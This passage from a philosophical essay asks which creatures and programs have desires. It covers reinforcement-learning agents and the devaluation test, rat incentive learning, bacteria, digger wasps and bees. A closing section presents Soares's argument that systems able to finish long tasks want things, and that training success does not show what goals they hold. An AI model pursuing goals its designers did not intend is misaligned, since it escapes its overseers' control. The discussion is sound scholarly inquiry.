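Two kinds of algorithm show how an agent could pass or fail the test. Both belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. A *model-free* learner stores one number, Q(*a*), for each action *a*. Every time it performs the action, it updates the number:

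new Q(*a*) = Q(*a*) + α[*r* − Q(*a*)]

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. The part in brackets is the same difference between received and expected reward that drives learning in Schroeder's theory of desire. If the action's average reward stays the same, Q(*a*) settles near that average.

A *model-based* learner stores two sorts of number. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and V(*o*) is what the outcome is worth. It works out the value of an action when it needs to:

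value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) V(*o*)

In words, it multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose pressing a lever yields pellets, worth 1, and pulling a chain yields sugar, worth 0.6. Each action works nine times out of ten. After enough training, both learners value pressing at about 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and pulling at about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so both prefer to press. Then the pellets lose all their value.

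| Learner | Pressing | Pulling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, after training | 0.9 | 0.54 | Press |
| Model-based, pellets now worth 0 | 0 | 0.54 | Pull |
| Model-free, pellets now worth 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | Press |

The model-based learner switches at once, because V(pellets) is part of its calculation. The model-free learner goes on pressing. Its 0.9 combines how likely the food is with how good it is, and the two can't be recovered from that number. Only further experience of pressing can lower it. If α is 0.1 and pressing now brings nothing, Q falls by a tenth with each press. It is still 0.59 after four presses and drops to 0.53 after the fifth, when the learner changes to pulling. The learners' behavior therefore differs only in the first few presses, and an observer would have seen no difference during training.

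This is how the ranking could become the warehouse robot's own. V(*o*) corresponds to the ranking, and P(*o* | *a*) corresponds to the information about the aisles. The agent stores them separately, so either can change without the other, and combines them when it makes a decision.

Animals may have both ways of choosing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a model in which an agent balances the speed of habit against the accuracy of goal-directed choice. But brains need not run either algorithm exactly, and not everyone thinks that habits consist of stored values. On a view dating back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, but the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. In *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, habits depend only on which actions the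 animal has been performing, regardless of the outcomes. If either view is right, a habit is even less like a desire than a model-free learner's Q, since Q at least records how rewarding an action has been.

### Is hunger a desire?

Experiments by Dickinson and his colleagues suggest that hunger does not directly set the value of food, so V(pellets) does not simply go up when a rat gets hungry and down when it is full. Heyes and Dickinson mention one experiment in which rats went from being hungry to being thirsty. The change made them work harder for sugar solution than for dry pellets only if they had previously had the chance to consume both while thirsty.

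*Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture slides, describes a related 1991 experiment by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar solution and later drank some in another cage. Some became ill immediately, which gives rats an aversion to what they have drunk. The others became ill after a delay too long to create an aversion. Some rats in each group then tasted the sugar solution again, while the rest had only water. When the rats returned to the lever, illness had reduced pressing only in those that had become ill immediately *and* had tasted the sugar solution again.

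So a rat can go on working for something that it would dislike if it got it. In terms of the formula, the illness changed how the rat would react to sugar, but V(sugar) kept its old value until the rat had that reaction. Dickinson and Balleine called this process incentive learning. They concluded in 1994 that hunger and thirst don't determine the value of a goal directly, and that animals have to learn what something is worth to them in each state by experiencing it in that state. (When experimenters pair a food with illness more than once, the rat gets this experience the second time it meets the food.)

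Butlin (2017) argues in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* that these experiments are a reason to distinguish sharply between desires and basic drives, such as the drive for food, because the two influence action in different ways. He thinks that making this distinction is an advantage of his account over Schroeder's. On his view, hunger changes what an animal finds rewarding, and so affects its actions less directly than a desire does.

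Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, argues that hunger is a desire to eat, and that it doesn't come from a more general desire. He relies on two accounts of desire. On the first, a desire is a state that, simply by occurring, gives someone a reason to bring something about, though other reasons can outweigh it. On the second, which he adapts from Schroeder, a desire makes getting something a reward, so that the creature learns to do whatever led to it.

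Hunger seems to fit both accounts. Matthen imagines that by one in the afternoon he has had only a cup of coffee. If he notices his hunger, he has a reason to eat, and he eats. If he is absorbed in a difficult paper, he may not notice it, and then it doesn't make him act. If he has to examine a PhD student, he still wants to eat but waits. A compulsion or a mere habit would not depend in this way on being noticed and weighed against other things. His dog also eats when it is hungry, unless something distracts it or it has learned to wait for his word, and it doesn't need to know that food will restore its energy. Hunger also helps with learning. A hungry visitor who finds something delicious down an obscure street is more likely to go back when he is next hungry in that city.

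Schroeder thinks hunger is a brief desire that comes from a standing desire to keep the body's energy at the right level, and he attributes the standing desire to the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Matthen objects that this would make the return to the right energy level the reward, when even for rats the reward is clearly the food. Blood sugar doesn't recover until some time after eating.

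Matthen also asks why evolution would have used a desire to control eating. A barnacle can't travel, so it takes whatever food reaches it and never has to choose between eating and sleeping. An animal that moves around can't do everything at once, so its needs have to compete for control of the whole body, and he thinks desires are what compete.

Matthen points out that people get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something good, and even when they falsely believe that they ate less than usual at the last meal. So the body doesn't simply signal that it is short of energy and rely on a general desire to be healthy to make us eat. Hunger doesn't indicate any single fact in all these cases, but over the long run they are all good occasions to eat.

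Matthen says his disagreement with Butlin and Schroeder comes down to what it means for one desire to be derived from another. He thinks a person reaches a derived desire by reasoning, while they allow other ways of deriving it. But this doesn't seem to be the whole disagreement, because Butlin denies that hunger is a desire, derived or not.

Matthen could reply that if thirst is a desire to *drink*, the thirsty rat may have it and simply not know that sugar solution is good for thirst. The rat would then fail to work for the solution because it lacks knowledge, not because it lacks the desire. This reply is harder to make about the rat that became ill. It had learned that pressing brought sugar, and it had an aversion to sugar, but the aversion made no difference to its pressing until it tasted sugar again. One could insist that the aversion was a desire the rat had yet to discover, but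 then the old value of sugar, rather than that desire, was guiding the lever pressing.

Hunger may control actions more directly when they are closer to eating. A change in hunger seems to affect how readily a rat goes to the food tray without any new learning, but the rat has to relearn the food's value before its lever pressing changes. So whether hunger passes the integration condition depends on which decisions count, because hunger guides eating directly but planned work for food only indirectly. Butlin's argument suggests that if a desire has to guide choices among means, an animal needs learned values for particular outcomes. On Matthen's view, an animal can want to eat as soon as hunger competes with other motives for control of what it does.

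### Programs that learn from reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning call their programs "agents" by convention. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects that the name assumes what needs to be shown, and recommends the neutral word "policy" for the trained program. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that the name is accurate for reinforcement learning programs, though not for every program that learns.

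He begins with a problem for Dretske. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it received the correct label for each picture and used it to adjust its connections. Some pattern of activity inside it came to occur when the picture showed a panda, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because it occurred then. On Dretske's theory, this would make labelling the picture an action, and AlexNet an agent. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, and nobody thinks a heart is an agent.

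Butlin thinks the difference is that AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture comes next. A program that learns to play a video game affects what happens next with every move. It also has to make moves that earn nothing now but make it possible to score later. A common method, Q-learning, deals with this by using a different learning signal:

learning signal = *R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

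Q(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the immediate reward. Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action in the next situation, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a player must fetch a key, which scores nothing, and then open a chest, which scores 1. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half of the learning signal to the old value. In the first game, fetching the key gives a signal of 0 and opening the chest gives a signal of 1, so the value of opening the chest rises to 0.5. In the second game, fetching the key gives a signal of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its value rises to 0.225. The program now assigns a positive value to fetching the key, even though this scores nothing itself, because it makes opening the chest possible.

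Butlin calls this behaviour instrumental, and considers it enough for a basic form of agency. But the program in the example is still a model-free learner. The value 0.225 doesn't record that there is a chest, or that the chest is the reason to fetch the key. If the chest became worthless, the program would keep fetching the key until it had lost enough points to learn to stop. So a program can be an agent in Butlin's minimal sense and still fail the devaluation test.

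Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes this minimal agency from agency that we could reasonably call acting for reasons. He thinks reinforcement learners are capable of the second kind if they use a model of their environment to work out what various actions would lead to before choosing one. A program that did this would predict that the key leads to a worthless chest, and would leave the key alone.

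Others think model-free learners can act purposefully. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) compare them to fast, automatic human thinking, and model-based learners to slow, deliberate thinking. People do many purposeful things without deliberating, such as braking when a car pulls out. But a driver who brakes automatically can also decide that she no longer wants to go to work, and turn round. Her automatic reactions serve aims that she can give up, whereas a purely model-free learner has only automatic reactions.

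A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* suggests that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and go, seems fairly goal-directed even without the part that searches ahead, and so does AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Both play skilfully, but if they have learned only which moves tend to win, making winning worthless would not immediately change how they played.

They may have learned more than that. "Model-free" describes how people built and trained a program, and a large network could learn to plan during training without anyone designing it to. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The essay is mostly about model-based learners, whose programmers built in the planning and can point to where the program stores its values.

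Byrnes describes such a learner as an agent joined to a "little demon." The agent makes plans according to its desires, though it starts with none, and the demon edits those desires. If the agent rates a situation's desirability at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. The demon doesn't understand the world or the desires it edits, and only adjusts them toward the rewards.

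So the agent usually doesn't want reward itself. A child learns that eating sweets predicts a reward, and so comes to want sweets. Later she may learn that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. But by then her brain already expects the reward when she eats sweets, so there is no discrepancy to correct, and she doesn't start to want the brain signals.

The reward function in such a program is like the warehouse robot's unread ranking, because it ranks outcomes but the agent can't consult it when making a plan. If a programmer changed it overnight, the agent would make the same plans the next morning, just as the rat kept pressing for sugar that it would no longer like. But the reward function gradually changes the agent's desires through learning, whereas the unread ranking never changes anything. Schroeder identifies what a creature wants by what counts as a reward for it,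 so on his theory the desires are on the demon's side. If a desire has to be part of the decision itself, they are on the agent's side, where Byrnes puts them.

In Byrnes's account, hunger affects decisions more directly than in Dickinson and Balleine's. He thinks parts of the brain predict a plan's results, such as how likely it is to lead to eating a lot. When a person is hungry, the hypothalamus makes plans that score highly on this prediction more desirable, and when she is too full, it makes them less desirable. She doesn't have to learn by trial and error that eating is good when she is hungry and bad when she is full. Byrnes cites rats starved of salt as an example of this kind of adjustment. If he is right, the rats that had to taste sugar again before they stopped working for it don't show how drives generally affect decisions.

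### How much intelligence does integration take?

The model-based learner with the lever and the chain needs two probabilities, two values, two multiplications and a comparison. A few lines of code could do this, and the program would pass a test that an overtrained rat fails. Integration therefore requires the specific ability to track what actions lead to and how valuable the results are, and to combine the two when choosing, but not a general ability to solve problems. This counts as prediction and means-ends reasoning, so Bostrom's "perhaps intelligence" is right in that sense, though integration requires very little intelligence.

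General ability doesn't guarantee integration, either. A program that had learned excellent moves for every position in a game, and nothing else, would beat nearly everyone but fail the test, while the far less able lever program would pass.

Requiring a motivation to affect every decision it bears on before it counts as integrated would be too strict for people, since the woman who put sugar in her tea does want to give it up. Cherniak requires a creature to do some, but not all, of what its beliefs and desires make appropriate, and that seems a better standard here too. The integration condition would then allow a creature to have a desire that guides its deliberate choices but has no effect on its habits.

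Many people will still doubt that a few lines of code can want pellets. They could point out that "pellets" is only a label a programmer attached to a number, or that the program feels nothing when it gets them. These doubts are reasonable, but better planning would not resolve them, because a much better planner could also have outcomes labeled by a programmer and feel nothing when it reached them.

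## How simple can an animal be and still have desires?

If a few lines of code can meet the integration condition, an animal with a much smaller brain than a rat's might meet it too. The simple action theory doesn't even require a brain. We can start with single cells and then consider what each more complicated kind of animal can do that the simpler ones can't.

### Bacteria and paramecia

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugars and other nutrients. It is so short that the concentration of sugar hardly differs between its two ends, so it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago.

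1. Its flagella, long filaments that turn like propellers, push it forward in a fairly straight line for about a second.
2. Some of the flagella reverse. The bacterium tumbles on the spot and then sets off in a random direction.
3. Receptors on its surface respond to sugar. A slower chemical reaction keeps adjusting them to the current level, so they register changes in the concentration.
4. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often.

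The bacterium never steers, but it swims for longer when it happens to be heading towards more sugar, so it gradually gets closer to the source. If someone suddenly adds sugar evenly to the water, the bacterium swims straight ahead for a while, although no direction is better than any other. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that these bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can't use as food.

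The simple action theory implies that the bacterium wants sugar. Bennett's unity condition implies that it doesn't, because a single rule, that it tumbles less when the sugar concentration rises, covers everything the supposed desire would explain. The bacterium has a memory of a few seconds, which a thermostat lacks. But it doesn't learn to stop swimming towards a useless chemical, so it wouldn't meet Dretske's or Schroeder's conditions either.

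A paramecium is a single cell covered in tiny hairs, which it beats to swim and to sweep food towards its mouth. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, counts its swimming and eating as actions, although he doesn't think the paramecium represents a goal. One reason is that the whole organism swims, whereas only part of it lets proteins through its membrane. A paramecium can also succeed or fail at eating, by a standard that comes from its needs rather than from anything it has in mind.

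Defenders of the simple action theory could exclude thermostats by saying that acting requires a purpose. If Burge is right, an organism can act without having a purpose in mind, so defenders of the theory must either accept that paramecia have desires or say that desires require more than action.

It is hard to say which of a paramecium's activities are actions. Burge wants to exclude activities like shivering, coughing and sneezing. He suggests that in larger animals, actions are roughly what the central nervous system controls, and that something similar holds for simple organisms. But the central nervous system controls shivering and coughing too. A paramecium has no nervous system. Its nucleus helps to regulate nearly everything it does, including digestion, but the cell membrane and hairs do the steering. Some biologists object more generally that natural selection already explains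 why simple organisms seem to pursue goals, so calling them agents adds nothing.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor put the limit higher in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986). He thought that beliefs and desires involve mental representations, and critics objected that he had no principled way of saying which things have them. According to Silvers's "Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope" (1989), Fodor accepted that without a principled way to draw this line, there would be no good reason to deny beliefs and desires even to paper clips.

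Fodor answered by distinguishing properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the brightness of a light, from properties that don't, such as being a crumpled shirt. A law connecting light with movement could explain why a paramecium turns away from a lamp. No law connects crumpled shirts with anything, so someone who recognises one must infer what it is from its shape and shading and from what she knows about shirts. Fodor thought this inference requires mental representation. On his view, a creature that responds only to properties that figure in laws can't have desires, however sensibly it behaves.

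This distinction is difficult to apply. A person can recognise a shirt only because light from it reaches her eyes, so one could try to explain her response entirely by the pattern of light. Fodor could reply that she is responding to the shirt and not just to the light, but to say this he seems to need to know already that she represents shirts. Similarly, an insect that approaches flowers could be responding to the flowers or only to certain colours and smells. Silvers thought counterexamples left Fodor's arguments inconclusive.

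### The digger wasp

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside alone, then comes out and drags it in. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She came out, brought the cricket back to the entrance and went inside alone again. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

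Philosophers and cognitive scientists have often used this story to show that insect behaviour is mindless. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour. But *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) points out that Fabre's original account continues. At a second colony, wasps of the same species began pulling the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The next day Fabre tried a third place, where the wasps fell for the trick every time. He concluded that the adaptable wasps were a minority, but didn't say how he knew.

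Keijzer also worked out how later accounts came to omit the second colony's success. Later naturalists mostly repeated only the forty visits. In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells told that version in *The Science of Life*, but added in the same paragraph that the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had tested a wasp that did adapt. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who listed *The Science of Life* among his references, retold the story in a 1963 book on the brain. He left out both the Peckhams and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Hofstadter and Dennett quoted Wooldridge, and many others relied on them.

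Biologists who repeated the test got varied results:

| Who moved the prey | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | His first colony | One wasp went inside alone 40 times, and the others he tested were just as persistent |
| Fabre | His second colony | The first wasp pulled the cricket in after two or three attempts, and her neighbours did so sooner or later |
| The Peckhams | One wasp, on three days | She pulled the prey in after they had moved it four, four and seven times |
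| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before the wasp changed her behaviour |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Jane Brockmann | 31 wasps of *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 pulled the prey in early, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 didn't finish for other reasons |

Going back inside sometimes has a use. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round in the burrow, so they have to learn another way to turn before they can skip the visit. Brockmann thought the visit also helped keep prey from getting stuck. But twelve of her wasps repeated it every time she moved the prey, so it would be wrong to replace the old story with the claim that wasps always adapt.

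The test also covers very little of what digger wasps do. Baerends and his future wife found that *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once, each with a larva at a different stage. The wasp visits a nest without food, and later brings more or fewer caterpillars depending on how the larva has grown and how many caterpillars are left. The Baerendses showed this by using plaster nests and changing the number of caterpillars inside. Keijzer reports that a single inspection affected what the wasp did for the rest of that day and the next.

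So these wasps store information about a nest and use it when they are somewhere else. Neither a paramecium nor a thermostat does anything like that. This is better evidence about the wasp's mind than how she behaves when someone keeps moving her cricket. It doesn't prove that she *wants* her larva to be well fed, since she might follow an inborn rule that sets how many caterpillars to bring for each state of the nest.

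### Do bees have beliefs and desires?

In 2004 Carruthers accepted the usual account of the digger wasp, and said she seemed to have no idea of the overall goal of her behavior. But he argued that bees have simple beliefs and desires that combine to guide what they do.

His evidence came mostly from navigation. A honeybee can fly a winding route to some flowers and then fly straight home, because she keeps track of the distance and direction of each part of the journey. She also remembers landmarks and allows for the sun's movement across the sky. When she returns, she may perform a waggle dance that shows other bees the direction and distance of the food, so they can find flowers they have never visited. In 2005 Randolf Menzel and his colleagues used radar to follow bees they had moved to an unexpected place. At first the bees flew as if they were still where they had been caught. But after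 searching for a while, many flew straight to the hive, and some went to a feeder first.

Carruthers's argument from such findings goes roughly like this:

1. A bee stores information about where things are, such as the hive, water and different flowers.
2. What she is trying to do changes. At different times she may be after nectar, pollen, water or a new nest site.
3. The same information leads to different behaviour when she has different aims. She can use the location of some flowers to fly to them, to fly home from them or to direct other bees to them.
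4. Her aims also lead to different behaviour when she has different information.
5. So her behaviour comes from two kinds of state that can combine in many ways, including ways that produce a flight she has never made before. Carruthers thinks this is enough for beliefs and desires of a simple kind.

Biologists dispute how much information a bee has. In 2011 Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner described a computer model that took new shortcuts without an overall map. It stored the directions and distances to particular places and the appearance of landmarks, and combined these as it went along. Other evidence for an overall map has become weaker. James Gould had reported that bees ignored dances indicating food in the middle of a lake, as if they knew there couldn't be flowers there, but a 2008 study found that bees didn't reject such dances.

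However, Carruthers's argument doesn't depend on bees having a map. A memory of the distance and direction to the flowers would be enough if the bee could use it for more than one purpose. It is harder to establish whether her aims combine with her information. She may instead have separate systems for fetching nectar, returning home and dancing, each of which happens to use the same memory. These possibilities can be hard to tell apart in a creature with very few aims.

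Some philosophers object that thinking requires more general abilities. On this view, inspired by Gareth Evans, someone who can think that the cup is red and that the door is open must also be able to think that the door is red. A bee can probably combine only a few kinds of information, mainly about places and what is in them. Carruthers replies that people also fail the strictest version of this requirement, and that it is enough for a creature to recombine *some* of its ideas. Hurley's idea of islands of rationality suggests the same answer, although she was discussing reasons for action.

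Carruthers also discussed *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders and will take a long detour to reach its prey. In experiments published in 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed *Portia* on a platform from which it could see some prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To start on either route, it had to climb down to where it could no longer see the prey. The spiders still tended to take the correct route. This suggests that they can keep pursuing a goal while moving away from it, which an animal that only approaches whatever attracts it can't do.

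Navigation is better evidence of what information an insect has than of what it wants. Researchers can study what it wants by changing the value of a reward, as in the devaluation test with rats. In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and his colleagues taught crickets that an odour meant water. Once the crickets had drunk as much as they wanted, those with a little training no longer responded to the odour, but those with a lot of training still did. Rats show a similar change from goal-directed action to habit. But the water came whatever the crickets did, so the experiment doesn't show that they knew what their own actions led to. Thirst might also have affected their response to the odour directly.

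Bumblebees can compare rewards, but they don't always go on to choose the better one. In 2022, Cwyn Solvi and her colleagues reported training bumblebees on pairs of artificial flowers with different concentrations of sugar, then offering the flowers in new pairs. The bees preferred a flower that had been the better one in its original pair to a flower that had been the worse one in another pair, even when the second flower had contained more sugar. Bees that learned about one flower at a time could use their memory of its sweetness for an hour at most. Bumblebees seem to remember which flower in a pair was better after they have forgotten how sweet each one was.

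That way of choosing takes little computation and works well when the same flowers keep appearing together, but it represents less than the model-based learner's table of values. Whether it counts as wanting one flower more than another depends on how much a desire has to represent.

On pleasure theories, we would also need to know whether insects enjoy anything. In another 2022 study, Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona and her colleagues let 45 bumblebees walk to food along a clear path with small wooden balls on either side. The bees often left the path to roll the balls, although they got nothing for it. Individual bees did this between 1 and 117 times. In a second experiment, bees came to prefer the colour of a chamber where they had found balls to roll. So food isn't the only thing that attracts them. But rolling might be an inborn behaviour that helps them practise handling flowers, and neither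 experiment shows that it feels good.

### Are drives enough?

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny gave an evolutionary reason to expect more animals to have beliefs than desires. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) sets out this argument and criticises it.

Sterelny begins with animals that respond to a single signal. A cockroach has hairs on its head that detect gusts of air, and a gust makes it run. This usually works, because a gust often signals a predator. But relying on one signal can be dangerous. Some predators flash like a firefly looking for a mate, and eat the fireflies that come. Sterelny calls an environment *transparent* if simple signals reliably show an animal what matters to it, and *hostile* if other animals produce misleading ones.

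Animals in a hostile environment can benefit from using several signals at once. A reed warbler deciding whether to throw an egg out of its nest takes account of the egg's size, colour and markings, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been nearby. Animals can also benefit from having several possible responses. An animal that detects a predator might run away, approach it or become more watchful. Sterelny thinks that when an animal combines many signals with many responses, it can develop states that track the world without being tied to any particular behaviour. He calls these decoupled representations and regards them as similar to beliefs.

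Sterelny doesn't think desires evolve in the same way, even though an animal with many possible responses has to choose among them. He thinks an animal's own body is usually transparent to it. Evolution doesn't favor deception between parts of the same animal, so it should make the body's signals of thirst or hunger more reliable over time. If a dry mouth already makes an animal look for water, it isn't clear what the animal would gain by also representing drinks as something it wants. When several drives are active at once, an inborn ranking can determine which one it follows.

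Sterelny thinks that our ancestors, and perhaps some other animals, evolved preferences that go beyond drives. These preferences let them work towards things that bring no immediate reward, and cope with needs that are new to their species. By "preferences" he means representations of goals, like those a bridge or chess player uses in planning. But he doubts that even people use such representations to choose everything they do.

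Spurrett replies first that the body isn't so transparent. Artificial sweeteners stimulate receptors that evolved to detect sugar. Receptors for salt also respond to how much sodium is already in the body, so their signals are ambiguous. To judge how cold it is, a person's brain has to combine signals from receptors spread unevenly over the skin. The nose has about eight cold receptors for each warm one, the cheeks have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. None of this involves deception, but the brain still has to interpret the signals to tell what the body needs.

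His second reply would hold even if the body's signals were perfect. An animal can know that it is cold without knowing whether to shiver, huddle with others or go somewhere warmer. Actions also have several good and bad effects at once. Most food contains water, so eating helps with thirst as well as hunger, and a good place to feed may also be dangerous.

Suppose an animal is slightly thirsty and very hungry, so that a unit of food is worth five times as much to it as a unit of water. It can go to a pool with three units of water, or to a bush whose berries would give it two units of water and two of food. If its inborn ranking puts thirst first, it will go to the pool, because there is more water there. An animal that added everything up would calculate

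pool = 3 × 1 = 3

bush = (2 × 1) + (2 × 5) = 12

and go to the bush. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, says that fixed rankings "leave money on the table" in this way. He concludes that evolution will favour preferences where an animal can use the same body in many ways, and where what it gains by choosing better is worth the cost of the extra brain. By preferences he means states that represent how valuable the available actions are in the animal's present situation. To do this well, they need a common scale on which an animal can compare food with water, rest or safety.

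Bumblebees seem to make trade-offs of this kind. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues gave them a choice between feeders with a 40 per cent sugar solution and others with between 10 and 40 per cent. The researchers sometimes heated the feeders in the first group to 55°C, which is hot enough to be harmful. When the unheated feeders were just as sweet, the bees avoided the hot ones. But the less sugar the unheated feeders contained, the more the bees fed from the hot ones. The bees told the feeders apart by colours they had learned, so they weren't simply reacting to heat and sugar as they touched them. An animal that always put avoiding heat above getting sugar, or the other way round, would not behave like this.

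Sterelny could say that bees have two drives of varying strength and follow the stronger one. Spurrett accepts that if drives represent how strong an animal's needs are, they play much the same role as his preferences. He also agrees that fixed rankings are sometimes better, since they are quick and take little effort, and an animal that has just seen a predator shouldn't spend long comparing its options. So they partly disagree about words. Sterelny is asking when animals began to represent goals, while Spurrett is asking when they began to represent how valuable their options are.

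### Preferences without beliefs

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett goes further and argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like belief. Things that work well together needn't appear at the same time, so this is possible even though desires seem useless without beliefs. For example, people patented a way of storing food in tins more than forty years before anyone had a general-purpose tin opener.

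Spurrett's main evidence is model-free reinforcement learning. A model-free program ranks the actions it can take in each situation, so it has preferences in his sense, but it has no separate model of the world. It can still learn to choose well, which shows that preferences can be useful without anything like beliefs. Beliefs seem much less likely to be useful without preferences, because an animal would gain nothing from representing the world in detail if this never affected what it did.

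Spurrett warns that computer programs can be misleading here. A program that learns chess usually receives the exact position of every piece, whereas an animal would have to work out from what it sees which piece is a bishop. Most such programs don't have to control a body either. Because animals do, Spurrett adds that an animal with a separate limb for every activity would be enormous, so real animals use the same limbs for many things. A dog can't walk and scratch itself at the same time, so something in its nervous system has to determine which it does. Fixed reflexes could do this, but the nervous system could also compare how valuable the options are.

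Experiments on monkeys have found such comparisons close to where the brain controls movement. The monkeys could look at either of two targets to earn juice. Before a monkey moved its eyes, the activity of the brain cells for each target varied with how much reward the monkey could expect from looking there. Monkeys have more complicated minds than Spurrett's argument requires, but the finding shows that a brain can represent value without first processing it through a detailed representation of the world.

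A critic could object that even these simple creatures have beliefs, since an animal that prefers drinking when dehydrated has to detect that it is dehydrated, and perhaps that there is water in front of it. Spurrett answers that detecting something isn't enough for belief. A belief-like state should be able to affect behaviour when the thing it represents is absent, as the digger wasp's memory of her nest does. If detection were enough, a cockroach's response to a gust of air would involve a belief too.

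If Spurrett is right, an animal can have desires without being capable of beliefs. Smith and Davidson both make belief a requirement for desire, so either could be right about which creatures have beliefs and still wrongly deny that some others have desires.

They can reply that Spurrett's preferences aren't desires. He sometimes calls them minimal desires, but in *The Descent of Preferences* he says having them is "more modest than" having desires, because they needn't be conscious or play any part in reasoning. A more basic difference is that a desire is for some state of affairs, whereas a ranking of actions leaves out what the actions are for. A pigeon might prefer pecking to preening without representing the grain that makes pecking worthwhile. Such a pigeon would also fail the devaluation test. Schroeder could answer that the pigeon wants grain if it represents grain as a reward and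 learns from it. But this requires some representation of grain, so a program that only receives a number wouldn't have desires on his account.

Spurrett claims only that preferences *could* have come first. Beliefs and desires could instead have developed together from simpler states that both indicated a situation and prompted action, which Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations. For example, a firefly's response to a flash might both indicate that a mate is there and make the firefly approach. Spurrett points out that an animal with several such states would still have to choose when they prompted incompatible movements, so it could also benefit from preferences.

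### Small brains and missing abilities

A honeybee has roughly a million neurons, and a person has about 86 billion. Having so few neurons doesn't rule out having desires, because the number of neurons doesn't show what they do. The jumping spider *Portia* has a tiny brain, and it can still choose a detour. A small brain probably does limit how many things an animal can want and how detailed its desires can be.

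Testing for the ability that a theory requires would give better evidence. If Schroeder is right, we should test whether an animal learns from reward. Spurrett lists bees, flies, cockroaches, ants, crabs, crayfish, lobsters and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) among the animals that do. He says nematode worms apparently don't, although dopamine affects how they move. If Heyes and Dickinson are right, we should use the devaluation test. A failure would be stronger evidence if the animal had had time to learn the value of the food, and if it failed in several different tasks. Fabre's forty trials with one wasp tested only one step in one of its routines.

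Finding out how a behaviour works can help show whether it comes from a desire. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. Spurrett explains that they release a hormone during egg-laying that stops their mouths from moving. That is a good reason to think they have no desire to protect their young, and it doesn't depend on how big their brains are. But sea slugs can also learn from reward, so they may still want other things.

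## Can a highly intelligent system have no desires?

Sea slugs may want things without being very intelligent. Several theories of desire also allow the opposite case, a very intelligent system that wants nothing. On a pleasure theory, Sinhababu's Neutrals would be an example, and a brilliant game program that fails the devaluation test might be another. But the Neutrals are imaginary, and the program can do only one thing. A system may need desires to be good at long and varied work in the real world.

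### Long tasks and obstacles

Soares defended a view like this in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. AI systems were then bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. They also showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. His argument goes roughly like this:

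1. Anyone who attempts a long task in the real world will meet obstacles that they didn't foresee.
2. To finish the task, a system must find a way past each obstacle and then head for the same target again. If every obstacle sent it off towards a new target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
3. If a system brings about a result from many starting points and despite many obstacles, it wants that result "in the behaviorist sense".

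Soares illustrates this with a blender. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as if it had a goal. Soares makes no claim about what goes on inside such a system or whether it feels anything. He thinks wanting in this sense comes in degrees.

Soares also thinks that a system can be good at a task without wanting the result its designers had in mind. Our ancestors' desires for food, warmth and friends led them to have many descendants, but people's use of birth control suggests that humans weren't aiming for descendants. So if he is right, a system that can finish long tasks must want something, but we can't tell what from the tasks it was good at in training.

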